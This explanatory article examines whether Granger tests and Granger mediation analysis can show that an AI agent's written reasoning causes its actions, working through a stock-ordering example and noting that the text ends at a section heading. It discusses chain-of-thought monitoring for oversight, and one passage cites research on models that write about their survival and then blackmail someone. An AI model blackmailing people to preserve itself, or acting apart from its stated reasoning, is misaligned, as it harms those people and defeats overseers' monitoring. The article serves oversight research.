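# Can time-series mediation tests show whether an AI agent's reasoning steps cause its actions?

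## What does it mean for a reasoning step to cause an action?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, a neural network that generates text, to take actions such as running code, sending e-mails or placing orders. Agents work in turns, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each turn, the model receives new input, writes out some reasoning and requests an action, which the program then carries out. Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A step is one sentence or thought in the trace, and its prefix is everything in the model's context before that step.

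People who oversee agents read these traces for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious or harmful behaviour, so that someone can block the action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. The paper notes that misbehaving models often state their plans outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI has said that it uses such monitors to flag risky actions while training and evaluating its Astra model, according to a LessWrong post, *evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. In OpenAI's evaluation suite, *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors with access to the reasoning outperform monitors that see only the actions.

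None of this settles whether the reasoning produces the actions or merely accompanies them. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that monitoring would fail if the reasoning and the actions diverged. Statisticians have methods for similar questions. A Granger test checks whether past values of one series help to predict another, and Granger mediation analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable over time. Both can use logs that an agent has already produced, so they need no new runs. Whether they can reveal causes depends on how we define a cause.

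A monitor does not always need the reasoning to cause the action. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) distinguishes monitorability, which requires only that an observer can detect some property from a model's outputs, from faithfulness, which also requires the reasoning to reflect the decision causally. A trace that only accompanies theft can still help a monitor detect it. Causation matters once someone wants to change an action by correcting the reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who amends a diagnostic checklist and expects the diagnosis to follow. Causation also matters when explaining an action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that write about their own survival and then blackmail someone, and examines whether the stated reason influenced the blackmail.

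### Three structures behind one correlation

Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop. Each morning a coin toss decides whether its input contains a demand alert (Z = 1) or not (Z = 0). The agent writes a demand forecast, M, and then orders a quantity, R. In causal inference, Z is called the treatment, M the mediator and R the outcome.

Suppose the forecast follows the rule M = 100 + 40Z + U. U is some other influence, such as an unlogged remark by a supplier elsewhere in the prefix, that shifts the forecast by up to ten units either way and averages zero. The order could arise in three ways. In a causal chain, the alert changes the order only by changing the written forecast. In a common-cause structure, the alert changes the forecast and the order separately, and changing the forecast alone would not change the order. In a full connection, the alert changes the order both through the forecast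 and separately from it. The table gives a rule for each structure and the resulting orders on a morning when U is zero.

| Structure | Rule for the order | No alert | Alert | Alert, forecast edited to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | R = M + 10 | 110 | 150 | 110 |
| Common cause | R = 110 + 40Z + U | 110 | 150 | 150 |
| Full connection | R = 35 + 0.75M + 10Z + 0.25U | 110 | 150 | 120 |

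Substituting the forecast rule into any of the three structures gives R = M + 10, so their logs are identical. Forecast and order correlate perfectly in all three, and no statistic computed from Z, M and R can tell the structures apart, however many mornings the shop records. The coin toss establishes that the alert itself raises the order by 40 units, but not the route by which it does so.

Unlike the others, the last column describes an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside regardless of what would normally determine it. Here, an experimenter leaves the alert in place, replaces the agent's forecast of 140 with 100, and lets the agent continue. The order drops by 40 units under the causal chain, by 30 under the full connection, and not at all under the common-cause structure.

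U is an unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded common cause of two variables, here the forecast and the order. It could be a remark in the prefix or an estimate of demand that the network computes internally before it writes any number. If someone had recorded U, and the forecast had also varied a little independently of the alert and U, an analyst could have compared mornings with the same alert and the same U. The order would still have tracked the forecast in the causal chain but not in the common-cause structure. Logs can therefore sometimes replace an experiment, provided that they contain every common cause that matters.

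The names of the structures come from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It describes a model in the causal chain as reasoning and a model in the common-cause structure as explaining, meaning that it writes a justification for an answer it reached another way. In a fourth type, isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer. The follow-up, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), assigns models to types using two interventions. One swaps in randomised reasoning while the instruction stays fixed, and the other adds a misleading hint to the instruction while the reasoning stays fixed. A model counts as a causal chain if only the swapped reasoning significantly changes its answers, and as a common cause if only the hint does. Because the labels depend on significance tests, a weak effect in a small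 sample looks the same as no effect.

The full connection may be the normal case, because a language model generates each token from all the tokens before it, so both the alert and the forecast are available when it writes the order. Fu and colleagues suspect for this reason that real models mix reasoning with explaining. The mixture probably depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues argue that in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long series of dependent computations has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The trace must therefore play some causal role when a problem is hard enough. Ordering stock after an alert is simple enough that a model could do it without writing out any reasoning, so for such an agent the useful question is how much of the alert's effect on the order passes through the forecast.

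### Splitting an effect in two

Answering this question requires potential outcomes, which are the values an outcome would take under stated treatments. M(z) is the forecast the agent would write if the alert were z, and R(z, m) is the order it would place if the alert were z and the forecast were m. On any one morning, the shop observes only one of these orders and has to infer the others.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the standard definitions. With E for the average over mornings, they read as follows for the shop:

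- Total effect: E[R(1, M(1))] − E[R(0, M(0))]. Switch the alert on and let everything follow.
- Natural direct effect: E[R(1, M(0))] − E[R(0, M(0))]. Switch the alert on, but keep the forecast that the agent would have written without it.
- Natural indirect effect: E[R(0, M(1))] − E[R(0, M(0))]. Leave the alert off, but supply the forecast that the agent would have written with it.

Under the full connection, the forecast averages 100 with the alert off, M(0), and 140 with it on, M(1). The alert raises the order from 110 to 150, a total effect of 40. Turning the alert on while holding the forecast at 100 gives an order of 120, so the direct effect is 10. Leaving the alert off while setting the forecast to 140 gives an order of 35 + 105 = 140, so the indirect effect is 30. Three quarters of the alert's effect therefore passes through the written forecast. The causal chain would have given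 a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 40, and the common-cause structure would have given the reverse.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when the agent's rules are linear. Suppose the agent also orders 20 extra units whenever the alert is on and the forecast exceeds 120. The total effect rises to 60, but the direct and indirect effects remain 10 and 30, because neither is calculated with both the alert on and a high forecast. Pearl's general result accounts for the missing 20 units by reversing one of the changes: the total effect equals the direct effect of switching the alert on minus the indirect effect of switching it off. With the alert on, lowering the forecast from 140 to 100 reduces the order from 170 to 120, an indirect effect of −50, and 10 − (−50) = 60. An analyst who fits a linear model to such an agent will wrongly report direct and indirect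 effects that add up to the total.

Pearl also distinguishes natural effects from the controlled direct effect, which is the treatment's effect when the experimenter fixes the mediator at the same value for everybody. For the agent with the extra rule, the controlled direct effect of the alert is 10 units when the forecast is fixed at 100 and 30 units when it is fixed at 140. Experiments that edit reasoning traces often fix the mediator in this way by inserting a chosen text, so their results may depend heavily on which text they insert.

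Natural effects are harder to measure in people. A researcher would have to observe what a patient does untreated, then treat the same patient while holding that behaviour fixed, and Pearl remarks that such repeat tests are rarely feasible. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) credits the definition of the natural direct effect to Robins and Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect in 1992. With a software agent, an experimenter can restore the same prefix, run the agent without the alert, copy its forecast and paste it into a run with the alert. Logs don't contain such paired runs, so any estimate from them has to rely on assumptions.

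### One treatment, one outcome

The notation R(z, m) relies on one of those assumptions, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), because it gives each morning exactly one order for each combination of alert and forecast. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) divides SUTVA into two parts. A treatment must have the same effect on an individual however the individual came to receive it, and that effect must not depend on what treatments other individuals receive.

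Their example for the part about versions is a trial that assigns people to cycle thirty miles a week but doesn't record who rides on hills and who rides on the flat. If the two kinds of ride affect the same person's weight differently, "the effect of cycling" has no single value. In the shop, "forecast edited to 100" might mean a changed digit, or a new sentence explaining that demand looks weak. If the agent orders differently in the two cases, that label covers two different treatments.

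The part of SUTVA about other individuals applies here to turns, so Monday's alert must not affect Tuesday's order. But Monday's large delivery is still on the shelves on Tuesday, and an agent that reads the stock count will order less. This is called carryover, and it can affect any agent with memory of earlier turns. Neither part of SUTVA covers confounding, which *Observational birth cohorts for causal and predictive inference*, a medical review, lists separately as exchangeability. The coin toss prevents confounding of the alert's effect, but it didn't determine the forecast, so the forecast's effect may still be confounded.

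### Plausible, accurate and causal reasoning

Discussions of reasoning traces often run together three properties that a trace can have in any combination.

Plausibility is how convincing the text seems to a reader. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) contrasts a narrative that convinces people with one that reflects the agent's actual decision process. Sentences that look equally important to a reader can differ widely in their effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. Two self-checking steps read almost alike, but one left the model's chance of reaching its final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

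A trace is accurate if it correctly describes the computation behind the action, though it may still leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to tests that label a trace unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that swayed the answer. They argue that any account in words compresses a computation spread across a whole network. They also find that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

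Whether a reasoning step causes an action is a separate question from whether it gives the true reason for the action. Suppose the agent writes that seasonal demand is up and forecasts 140, when only the alert moved the number. The stated reason is inaccurate, but if the order follows the forecast, the forecast still causes the order. Now suppose the model computes the order directly from the alert and adds, truthfully, that it is ordering 150 because of the alert. Deleting that sentence would leave the order at 150, so the sentence is accurate but doesn't cause the order. Macar and colleagues similarly point out that a trace can affect behaviour without straightforwardly explaining the model's internals.

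Some papers use "faithful" to mean accurate, some to mean causal, and some to mean both. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes a consistency-based definition, which compares the written steps with the correct ones, from a stronger definition based on intervention. It notes that consistency cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from explanation after the fact. *RFEval* (2026) requires both internal consistency and causal influence, but it counts influence as present if an inserted argument changes either the later reasoning or the answer. A trace could therefore meet the influence requirement even if the action stayed the same.

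Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the most exact distinctions. A trace is sufficient if knowing it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, complete if the prompt then adds almost no further information, and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. They stress that transcripts alone cannot establish necessity, which requires an intervention. The shop example supports this. Because the order always equals the forecast plus ten, the logs of all three structures score perfectly on sufficiency and completeness, even those of the full connection, where a quarter of the alert's effect bypasses the forecast.

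## What does a Granger test show?

The shop's logs contain a forecast M and an order R for every turn. The forecasts and the orders each form a time series, so a Granger test can check whether the forecasts help predict the orders.

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, began with an ideal case. Predict the next order as well as possible from all the information in the universe up to now. Then predict it again from the same information with the past forecasts left out. The forecasts cause the orders, in Granger's sense, if leaving them out makes the prediction worse:

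σ²(next order | all past information) < σ²(next order | all past information except past forecasts)

Here σ² is the variance of the prediction error. *grangersearch* (2026), a paper about software for running these tests, traces the definition to the principles that a cause comes before its effect and that it contains information about the effect that is unavailable elsewhere.

Granger's definition requires all the information in the universe, a requirement he called "completely unreal". For practical use, he replaced it with a chosen set of recorded series and considered only linear predictions. Any result therefore depends on which series are included, and Granger warned that leaving out a relevant one could produce "spurious causality". He also wrote that his definition is "based entirely on the predictability of some series". Carlson and Shephard (2026) quote this remark in *When are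 time series predictions causal?* and conclude that Granger causality is "not really about causality, but about prediction".

### The regression and the F-test

Analysts usually run the test with a vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model in which each series depends on past values of all of them. With two series and p past values, or lags, of each, the model for the shop is:

- R(t) = a + b₁R(t−1) + … + bₚR(t−p) + c₁M(t−1) + … + cₚM(t−p) + e(t)
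- M(t) = a′ + b′₁M(t−1) + … + b′ₚM(t−p) + c′₁R(t−1) + … + c′ₚR(t−p) + e′(t)

The analyst estimates the constants a, b and c from the logs. The new errors, e(t) and e′(t), are the part of each value that the past does not predict. The forecast Granger-causes the order if any of c₁ to cₚ differs from zero. If any of c′₁ to c′ₚ also differs from zero, each series helps to predict the other, which Granger calls feedback.

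To test this, the analyst fits the first equation twice, with and without the forecast's lags. *Granger causality test for heteroskedastic and structural-break time series* (2023) describes the whole procedure as an F-test that compares two regressions. If S₀ is the sum of squared errors without the forecast's lags, S₁ the sum with them, and n the number of turns, then

F = [(S₀ − S₁) / p] ÷ [S₁ / (n − 2p − 1)]

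F's numerator is the improvement per added lag, and its denominator estimates the remaining error variance. When the forecast's lags have no predictive value, F is close to 1 on average. With one lag and 200 turns, F exceeds 3.9 by chance about one time in twenty.

The analyst has to choose p, the number of lags. With too few, the test may wrongly attribute to the forecast a pattern that comes from the order's own earlier past. With too many, the test is less able to detect a real relationship. *Causality Analysis of COVID-19 Induced Crashes in Stock and Commodity Markets* (2025) picks the number that minimises the model's estimated prediction error. According to *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators* (2019), the usual large-sample tests remain valid if the selection rule's probability of choosing the right number approaches 1 as the data grow.

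The series should also be stationary, meaning their averages, variances and correlations across lags stay the same over time. If the shop is growing, forecasts and orders both rise from month to month, and each may seem to predict the other for that reason alone. A common remedy is to analyse changes between consecutive turns instead of levels. Short series need care even when stationary. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) points out that the F-test suits only serially independent observations, and derives replacements for finite samples that are serially dependent.

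### A strong result without any effect

An analyst can get all of this right and still be wrong about causes. Because the test relies on past values, suppose the agent now writes its forecast at the end of each turn and places the order at the start of the next, so that M(t) comes before R(t+1). Measure both as deviations from their averages. Let the unmeasured confounder U(t) be the network's hidden assessment of demand in turn t. It determines both the forecast and the next order:

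- M(t) = U(t) + noise
- R(t+1) = U(t) + separate noise

U and the two noise terms each have variance 1 and are independent of one another and across turns. The order's past therefore doesn't help predict it, so without the forecast, the analyst's best guess is the average order, with an error variance of 2.

The forecast improves on that guess because it shares U(t) with the next order. Their covariance is 1 and the forecast's variance is 2, so the regression coefficient is 1/2. The forecast predicts 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 of the order's variance (R-squared). With 200 turns and one lag, F = 0.25 ÷ (0.75/197), or about 66, far above the threshold of 3.9.

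Yet the forecast has no effect on the order. If someone raised the forecast by 10 units, the fitted model would predict an order 5 units higher, but U(t), and therefore the order, would not change. Collecting more data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain, because F rises to about 666 with 2,000 turns.

Recording the assessment would solve the problem. In a regression on both M(t) and U(t), the coefficient on the forecast falls to zero and the coefficient on the assessment rises to 1. An imperfect record helps much less. If the log contains a second reading of the assessment, with independent noise of the same size as the forecast's, the coefficient on the forecast falls only to one third, and F is still about 25. Granger discussed almost the same case and wrote that neither noisy reading would count as a cause once both were in the data. By his own definition, both still count as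 causes, because two noisy readings predict better than one.

Climate research shows both the value and the limits of adding series. Runge, Bathiany and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences*, compare methods on records from the western, central and eastern Pacific. Pairwise Granger tests linked every region to every other. A method that accounts for common drivers and indirect links came closer to the known circulation, in which trade winds carry warm surface air westward. But in data on sardines, anchovies and sea temperature off California, a Granger analysis found only a spurious link, even though the series included the common cause. A nonlinear method indicated that temperature affects both species.

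A spurious effect can hold as steady across settings as a real one. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from retail. Unrecorded consumer sentiment drives the sales of two product categories in every region, so one category predicts the other as reliably as a real cause would. A promotion can help separate the two cases if it changes how one category's sales influence another's in some of the regions. A real dependency changes in those regions, while one due to sentiment need not. The paper's method requires that someone has intervened in this way, but it doesn't require labels showing where. It can work out which regions had the intervention, at least in a linear model, if the change is large enough and affects at least one region but fewer than half.

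### When the forecast copies the assessment

If the forecast has no noise, so that M(t) = U(t), its coefficient rises to 1, R-squared to 0.5 and F to 197, although editing the forecast would still change nothing. Recording U no longer helps, because the forecast and the assessment are now identical columns of data. The analyst can give the forecast any weight w and the assessment the weight 1 − w without changing any prediction. Neither a regression nor a more flexible method can distinguish between them, because they match in every turn of the log.

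In this case the trace reports the assessment perfectly, so an analyst cannot separate the two possible causes. A nearly perfect report causes almost as much trouble. If the forecast's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, an analyst who has recorded U needs a hundred times as many turns, 20,000 instead of 200, to estimate the forecast's own coefficient with the same precision.

### A strong effect and a null result

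The opposite error is just as easy to construct. Suppose the agent ends each turn by copying its latest order into the forecast, and then bases the next order on what it has written:

- M(t) = R(t)
- R(t+1) = 0.8M(t) + noise

Raising the current forecast by 10 units raises the next order by 8. But the order's own past already contains all the information in the forecast, since R(t+1) = 0.8R(t) + noise also holds. Adding the forecast to the regression therefore doesn't improve the prediction of the next order, so the forecast does not Granger-cause the order.

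*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) analyses a similar example in which two series copy each other's last value at every step. It uses transfer entropy, which measures the information that one series' past gives about the other's next value beyond what the other's own past gives. Transfer entropy is zero here, although each series completely determines the other. The result carries over to Granger tests, because *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that the two measures are equivalent when the variables are normally distributed.

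The test does little better when the forecast is a slightly imperfect copy of the last order. If the order's noise has a variance of 1 and the forecast differs from the last order by noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, including the forecast reduces the error variance from 1.0064 to 1, which makes F about 1.3 with 200 turns. The forecast in the earlier example had no effect on the order but produced an F of 66. Janzing and colleagues similarly point out that noisy copying makes transfer entropy positive, but that transfer entropy still doesn't measure the strength of the influence correctly.

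Granger noted that if a series' own past predicts it exactly, nothing else can count as its cause under his definition. He conceded that this might seem contrary to common sense, but found it hard to think of a testable definition that would cover such series.

### Effects within a turn

In the original shop, the agent writes the forecast and places the order in the same turn. The alerts and other influences are independent from one morning to the next, so yesterday's forecast contains no information about today's order. A Granger test on lags will therefore usually find nothing, whether the order follows the written forecast completely, partly or not at all. The method detects only relations that take at least one time step, which Runge and colleagues list among its basic limits.

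Granger's definition of "instantaneous causality" covers links within a turn by adding the present value of one series to the prediction of the other. In a VAR, such a link appears as a correlation between the new errors e(t) and e′(t). *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (Barnett and Seth, 2016) describes the standard measure of this link, which for two single series equals −log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. The measure is the same in both directions, so it can't show which series influences the other. In an agent's log, the forecast comes before the order, but the correlation could still come from a hidden assessment that influences both. Granger mediation analysis therefore treats the correlation as a quantity to estimate.

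Another option is to record more often, which for an agent would mean logging every revision of the forecast rather than one value per turn. Granger suspected that many apparent same-time effects in economics came from slow recording. If one series affects another after one day but the data cover only every second day, the delay disappears. In a model by Barnett and Seth, who study brain signals, measured Granger causality shrinks exponentially as the gap between samples grows beyond the time that a signal takes to travel. It can also nearly vanish at particular sampling rates and recover at slower ones. They also note that coarse sampling can create Granger relations that are absent at the finer scale.

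### When a prediction gives the effect of an intervention

Under some conditions, a coefficient estimated from logs equals the result an experiment would give. Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, define a causal effect as what happens to one series after an intervention on another at a single moment. They assume that the intervention does not affect anything earlier or any other series at the same moment, which rules out effects within a time step. They also assume that it influences the future only through the value it sets.

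Their main result adapts the back-door criterion, Pearl's rule for choosing which variables an analyst must hold constant. The recorded series must contain enough information that, given their history, later orders depend on the forecast in the same way whether the agent wrote it or someone else set it. If this holds and the series are jointly normal, the VAR coefficient is the causal effect. In a model with one lag, setting the forecast to m units above its average raises the expected next order by c₁ × m. For orders further ahead, the analyst multiplies the coefficients along each route from the forecast to the order, then adds the products.

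One of their examples shows that the same logs can be adequate for estimating one effect and misleading for another. To use the shop with illustrative numbers, suppose a stronger alert raises the forecast one turn later by 0.5 per unit, and the forecast raises the order one turn after that by 0.5 per unit. The alert's effect on the order is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A hidden assessment also raises the forecast after one turn and the order after two, each by 1 per unit, and all the noise terms have equal variance. A VAR on the three recorded series gives the forecast a coefficient of 1.0 in the equation for the order, twice its real effect. It also gives the alert a direct effect of −0.25 on the order, although the alert has no direct effect.

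The two errors cancel, because 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the analyst estimates the alert's total effect correctly but misestimates how much of it passes through the forecast. The hidden assessment influences the forecast but not the alert, so the back-door criterion holds only for the alert's effect. A mediation analysis also requires an estimate of the forecast's effect.

Recording more series does not always help. In another of their examples, the effect can be recovered from the logs only if the analyst records a series that influences the suspected cause. Recording a series that lies between the cause and the outcome does not make up for leaving that one out. It can also turn the Granger test negative, because the intermediate series already contains the information the cause would have added to the prediction.

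Eichler and Didelez conclude that Granger relations are "potentially" causal. They conclude more firmly that if one series does not Granger-cause another within a complete system, the first has no effect on the second at the next time step. The agent that copies its last order into the forecast would be a counterexample, but they assume that every series has some random variation of its own, which an exact copy lacks.

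The effect need not be linear. In *Nonparametric causal inference from observational time series through marginal integration*, Li, Ernest and Bühlmann (2016) predict the outcome for a fixed value of the cause under each history in the data, then average the predictions. They prove that this average approaches the true effect of the intervention as the data grow. Besides technical conditions, the proof assumes no hidden common causes, no effects within a time step, and enough lags to cover the system's memory.

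Carlson and Shephard state the condition in terms of potential outcomes, and their version allows for effects within a turn. They call the variable whose effect is being studied the assignment. Here, the assignment is the forecast M(t). Let H(t) be everything on record before the agent writes the forecast, including earlier material from the same turn. Let R(t+h; m) be the order that the agent would place h turns later if the forecast were m. The key condition is that, given H(t), the forecast is independent of R(t+h; m) for every m.

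This doesn't mean that the forecast is independent of the actual order, which it may well determine. It means that, among turns with the same recorded history, those with high forecasts are not turns in which the order would have been high anyway. Their Theorem 2 then says that, for any two forecasts m and m′,

E[R(t+h; m) − R(t+h; m′) | H(t)] = E[R(t+h) | H(t), M(t) = m] − E[R(t+h) | H(t), M(t) = m′]

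The left side is a causal effect, and the right side is a difference between two predictions that an analyst can estimate from logs. Because of the independence, the average of R(t+h; m) is the same among turns in which the agent wrote m as among all turns with that history. In the turns where the agent wrote m, the potential order R(t+h; m) is the order in the log, so the two sides are equal.

The theorem has simpler versions under stronger conditions. If the assignment is random and independent of everything else, the analyst can ignore the history and compare plain averages. The coin toss in the shop meets this condition for the alert but not for the forecast.

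The F of 66 was misleading because the condition did not hold. In that example, the next order would be U(t) plus noise whatever the forecast was, and the forecast also contains U(t), so the order and the forecast are correlated. Once the recorded history includes U(t), only random noise still varies in the forecast. The condition then holds, and the difference between the predictions is correctly zero.

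When the forecast is an exact copy of a recorded variable, it can take only one value given the history, so the independence condition holds trivially. But the log then contains no turns with the same history and a different forecast, so there is no data for one of the two predictions. Carlson and Shephard exclude this case in estimation by requiring every possible assignment to have a probability above zero, whatever the history.

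Their theorem also assumes that the analyst observes the assignment itself, not a rough measurement of it. Suppose the agent states its forecast in words and the analyst turns them into a score with independent random error. If the error has the same variance as the forecast, the estimated coefficient is half the true effect, even when the forecast is random.

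## How does Granger mediation analysis work?

A Granger test can't measure how much of the alert's effect on the order passes through the forecast, and it usually misses effects within a turn. Zhao and Luo (2017), in *Granger Mediation Analysis of Multiple Time Series with an Application to fMRI*, address both limits by combining a mediation model, which describes what happens within a turn, with a vector autoregression, which describes how each turn depends on earlier ones. They call the combination Granger mediation analysis (GMA).

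Granger mediation analysis was developed for brain scans. In the original experiment, a person receives a random signal to press a button or hold still, and the analysis is meant to estimate how much of the signal's effect on one brain region passes through another. In the shop example, the alert corresponds to the signal, the forecast to the intermediate region and the order to the final region.

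### The equations

Within turn t, the mediation model has one equation for the forecast and one for the order:

- M(t) = A·Z(t) + E₁(t)
- R(t) = C·Z(t) + B·M(t) + E₂(t)

All series are deviations from their averages, so the equations need no constants.

| Symbol | Meaning in the shop |
|---|---|
| A | How much an alert raises the forecast |
| B | How much one extra unit of forecast raises the order |
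| C | How much an alert raises the order if the forecast stays the same |
| E₁(t), E₂(t) | The parts of the forecast and the order that these effects leave unexplained |

The indirect effect of the alert is AB, its direct effect is C, and its total effect is C + AB. In the full connection from the first section, A = 40, B = 0.75 and C = 10, so the indirect effect is 30 and the direct effect is 10, as in that section.

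An ordinary mediation model treats E₁ and E₂ as fresh noise in every turn. GMA lets both depend on their past values. With one lag, the equations are:

- E₁(t) = ω₁₁E₁(t−1) + ω₂₁E₂(t−1) + ε₁(t)
- E₂(t) = ω₁₂E₁(t−1) + ω₂₂E₂(t−1) + ε₂(t)

The weight ω₂₁ measures how strongly an unexpectedly large order in one turn predicts a higher forecast in the next. The weight ω₁₂ measures the reverse, how strongly an unexpectedly high forecast predicts a larger order in the next turn. Zhao and Luo require the weights to be small enough that the effect of any surprise fades over time, which keeps the errors stationary.

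The new errors, ε₁ and ε₂, follow a normal distribution with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. They are independent from turn to turn, but within a turn they can be correlated, with correlation delta (δ). This correlation represents unmeasured confounding. If a supplier's remark raises the forecast and, separately, the order, δ is positive.

The log doesn't contain E₁ and E₂, but the analyst can replace them with recorded values. Yesterday's E₁ is M(t−1) − A·Z(t−1), and yesterday's E₂ is R(t−1) − C·Z(t−1) − B·M(t−1). Substituting these gives:

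- M(t) = A·Z(t) + φ₁Z(t−1) + ψ₁₁M(t−1) + ψ₂₁R(t−1) + ε₁(t)
- R(t) = C·Z(t) + B·M(t) + φ₂Z(t−1) + ψ₁₂M(t−1) + ψ₂₂R(t−1) + ε₂(t)

The new coefficients combine the old ones. For instance, φ₁ = −Aω₁₁ − Cω₂₁. The new equations are VAR equations with the alert added, and with the current forecast included in the equation for the order. For any chosen δ, the analyst can find the coefficients that make the logged data most probable and then calculate the weights ω from them.

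In Zhao and Luo's model, a treatment has zero net effect on later turns, although they write that this form allows such an effect. Suppose ω₁₁ is 0.5 and the other weights are zero. If yesterday's alert raised yesterday's forecast by A, the M(t−1) term adds 0.5A to today's forecast and the Z(t−1) term subtracts 0.5A. The effects cancel for any weights, because only the errors carry over and the errors don't depend on the alert.

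Read as rules for the agent's behaviour, the two forms also imply different effects from an edit. If someone had raised yesterday's forecast by 10 units, the original equations imply no change in today's forecast, while the rewritten equations imply a rise of 5 units. Both forms describe the same logs, so we cannot tell from the logs which is right. It is therefore safest to read A, B and C as effects within a turn.

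### What the method assumes

To give A, B and C a causal meaning, Zhao and Luo make five assumptions about a single series and add a sixth for data from several units:

- A1: The rule for assigning the treatment stays the same. The shop tosses the same coin every morning.
- A2: The equations are correct, including their linear form and the number of lags.
- A3: The log records the forecast and order that belong to the alerts the agent actually received.
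- A4: Given the earlier alerts, chance alone decides today's alert, and either result is possible.
- A5: The unmeasured confounder affects only its own turn, and its influence is linear and additive. A remark may raise Monday's forecast and order, but it can't independently raise Tuesday's.
- A6: The correlation δ is the same in every unit, for example in every shop of a chain.

A1 replaces SUTVA, which rules out effects between turns. Zhao and Luo consider that unrealistic for time series. *Granger Mediation Analysis for Multiple Time Series* (Luo, 2020) states some conditions that A2 implies: the treatment and the mediator must not interact, the effects must stay constant over time, and the treatment must not change the variances or the correlation of the new errors. The agent with the extra-order rule in the first section would violate the no-interaction condition. An agent whose forecasts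 become more erratic after an alert would violate the condition on the errors.

The coin toss identifies A and the total effect, but it doesn't set the forecast, so confounding can still bias estimates of B and C. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* likewise says that randomising the treatment in a study of a social programme doesn't identify the mechanism through which the programme works.

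Standard mediation analysis fills this gap by assuming that the mediator is as good as random among units with the same treatment. *Functional Mediation Analysis with an Application to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data* (2018) assumes there are no unmeasured confounders of the mediator and outcome, but calls this a strong assumption in practice, especially when both are brain activity. GMA drops the assumption and represents the confounding with δ, whose value the analyst then needs to find.

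### Why one log cannot reveal the confounding

Data from a single series cannot determine δ (Theorem 1 in Zhao and Luo's paper). The likelihood is how probable the logged data are under a model. For every δ between −1 and 1, the other parameters can be adjusted so that the likelihood reaches the same maximum. A δ of 0 therefore fits the log as well as a δ of 0.5 or −0.9.

Counting the unknowns shows why. Leave out earlier turns for simplicity, since they don't change the argument. The log reveals A, the total effect of the alert, and σ₁, the spread of the forecast around what the alert explains. It also reveals two facts about the part of the order that the alert doesn't explain:

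- its covariance with the unexplained part of the forecast, which equals Bσ₁² + δσ₁σ₂
- its variance, which equals B²σ₁² + 2Bδσ₁σ₂ + σ₂²

These two equations contain three unknowns: B, σ₂ and δ. A strong link between forecast and order could come from a large B or a large δ. More turns would make the estimates of the covariance and the variance more precise, but they wouldn't add a third equation.

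### What happens when the analyst assumes no confounding

Many mediation analyses set δ to 0, and the resulting bias follows from a short calculation. When the new errors are correlated, the forecast's error helps to predict the order's. For a given ε₁, the average value of ε₂ is kε₁, where

k = δσ₂/σ₁

If we again leave out earlier turns, ε₁ is simply M − A·Z. Substituting this into the equation for the order gives:

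R = C·Z + B·M + k(M − A·Z) + remaining noise

R = (C − kA)·Z + (B + k)·M + remaining noise

Because the remaining noise is unrelated to both the alert and the forecast, a regression of the order on these two variables estimates B + k instead of B, and C − kA instead of C. The total effect is still correct, because (C − kA) + A(B + k) = C + AB, but the split between direct and indirect effects, which the shop wanted to know, is wrong.

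For example, suppose A = 0.5, B = 1 and C = 0.5, with forecasts and orders measured in tens of units. An alert then raises the order by 5 units through the forecast and by another 5 directly. If δ = 0.5, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, then k = 1, and an analyst who assumes no confounding estimates B as 2 and C as 0. The analyst would report an indirect effect of 0.5 × 2 = 1, twice the true value, and no direct effect.

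Suppose the forecast has no effect on the order, so B = 0, and the other values stay the same. The analyst estimates B as 1 and C as 0, and reports an indirect effect of 0.5 with no direct effect. The forecast looks like a full mediator, although the alert affects the order only directly. The test could therefore identify a reasoning step as a full mediator even if the step had no influence on the action.

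The formula also explains why the logs in the first section were identical. In both the common-cause structure and the full connection, the unexplained parts of the forecast and the order came entirely from the supplier's remark, so δ was 1. In the common-cause structure, k was 1, B was 0 and C was 40, so a regression gives B = 0 + 1 = 1 and C = 40 − 40 = 0. In the full connection, k was 0.25, B was 0.75 and C was 10, so a regression gives B = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and C = 10 − 10 = 0, which are again the same values as in the causal chain.

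### Trying different values of delta

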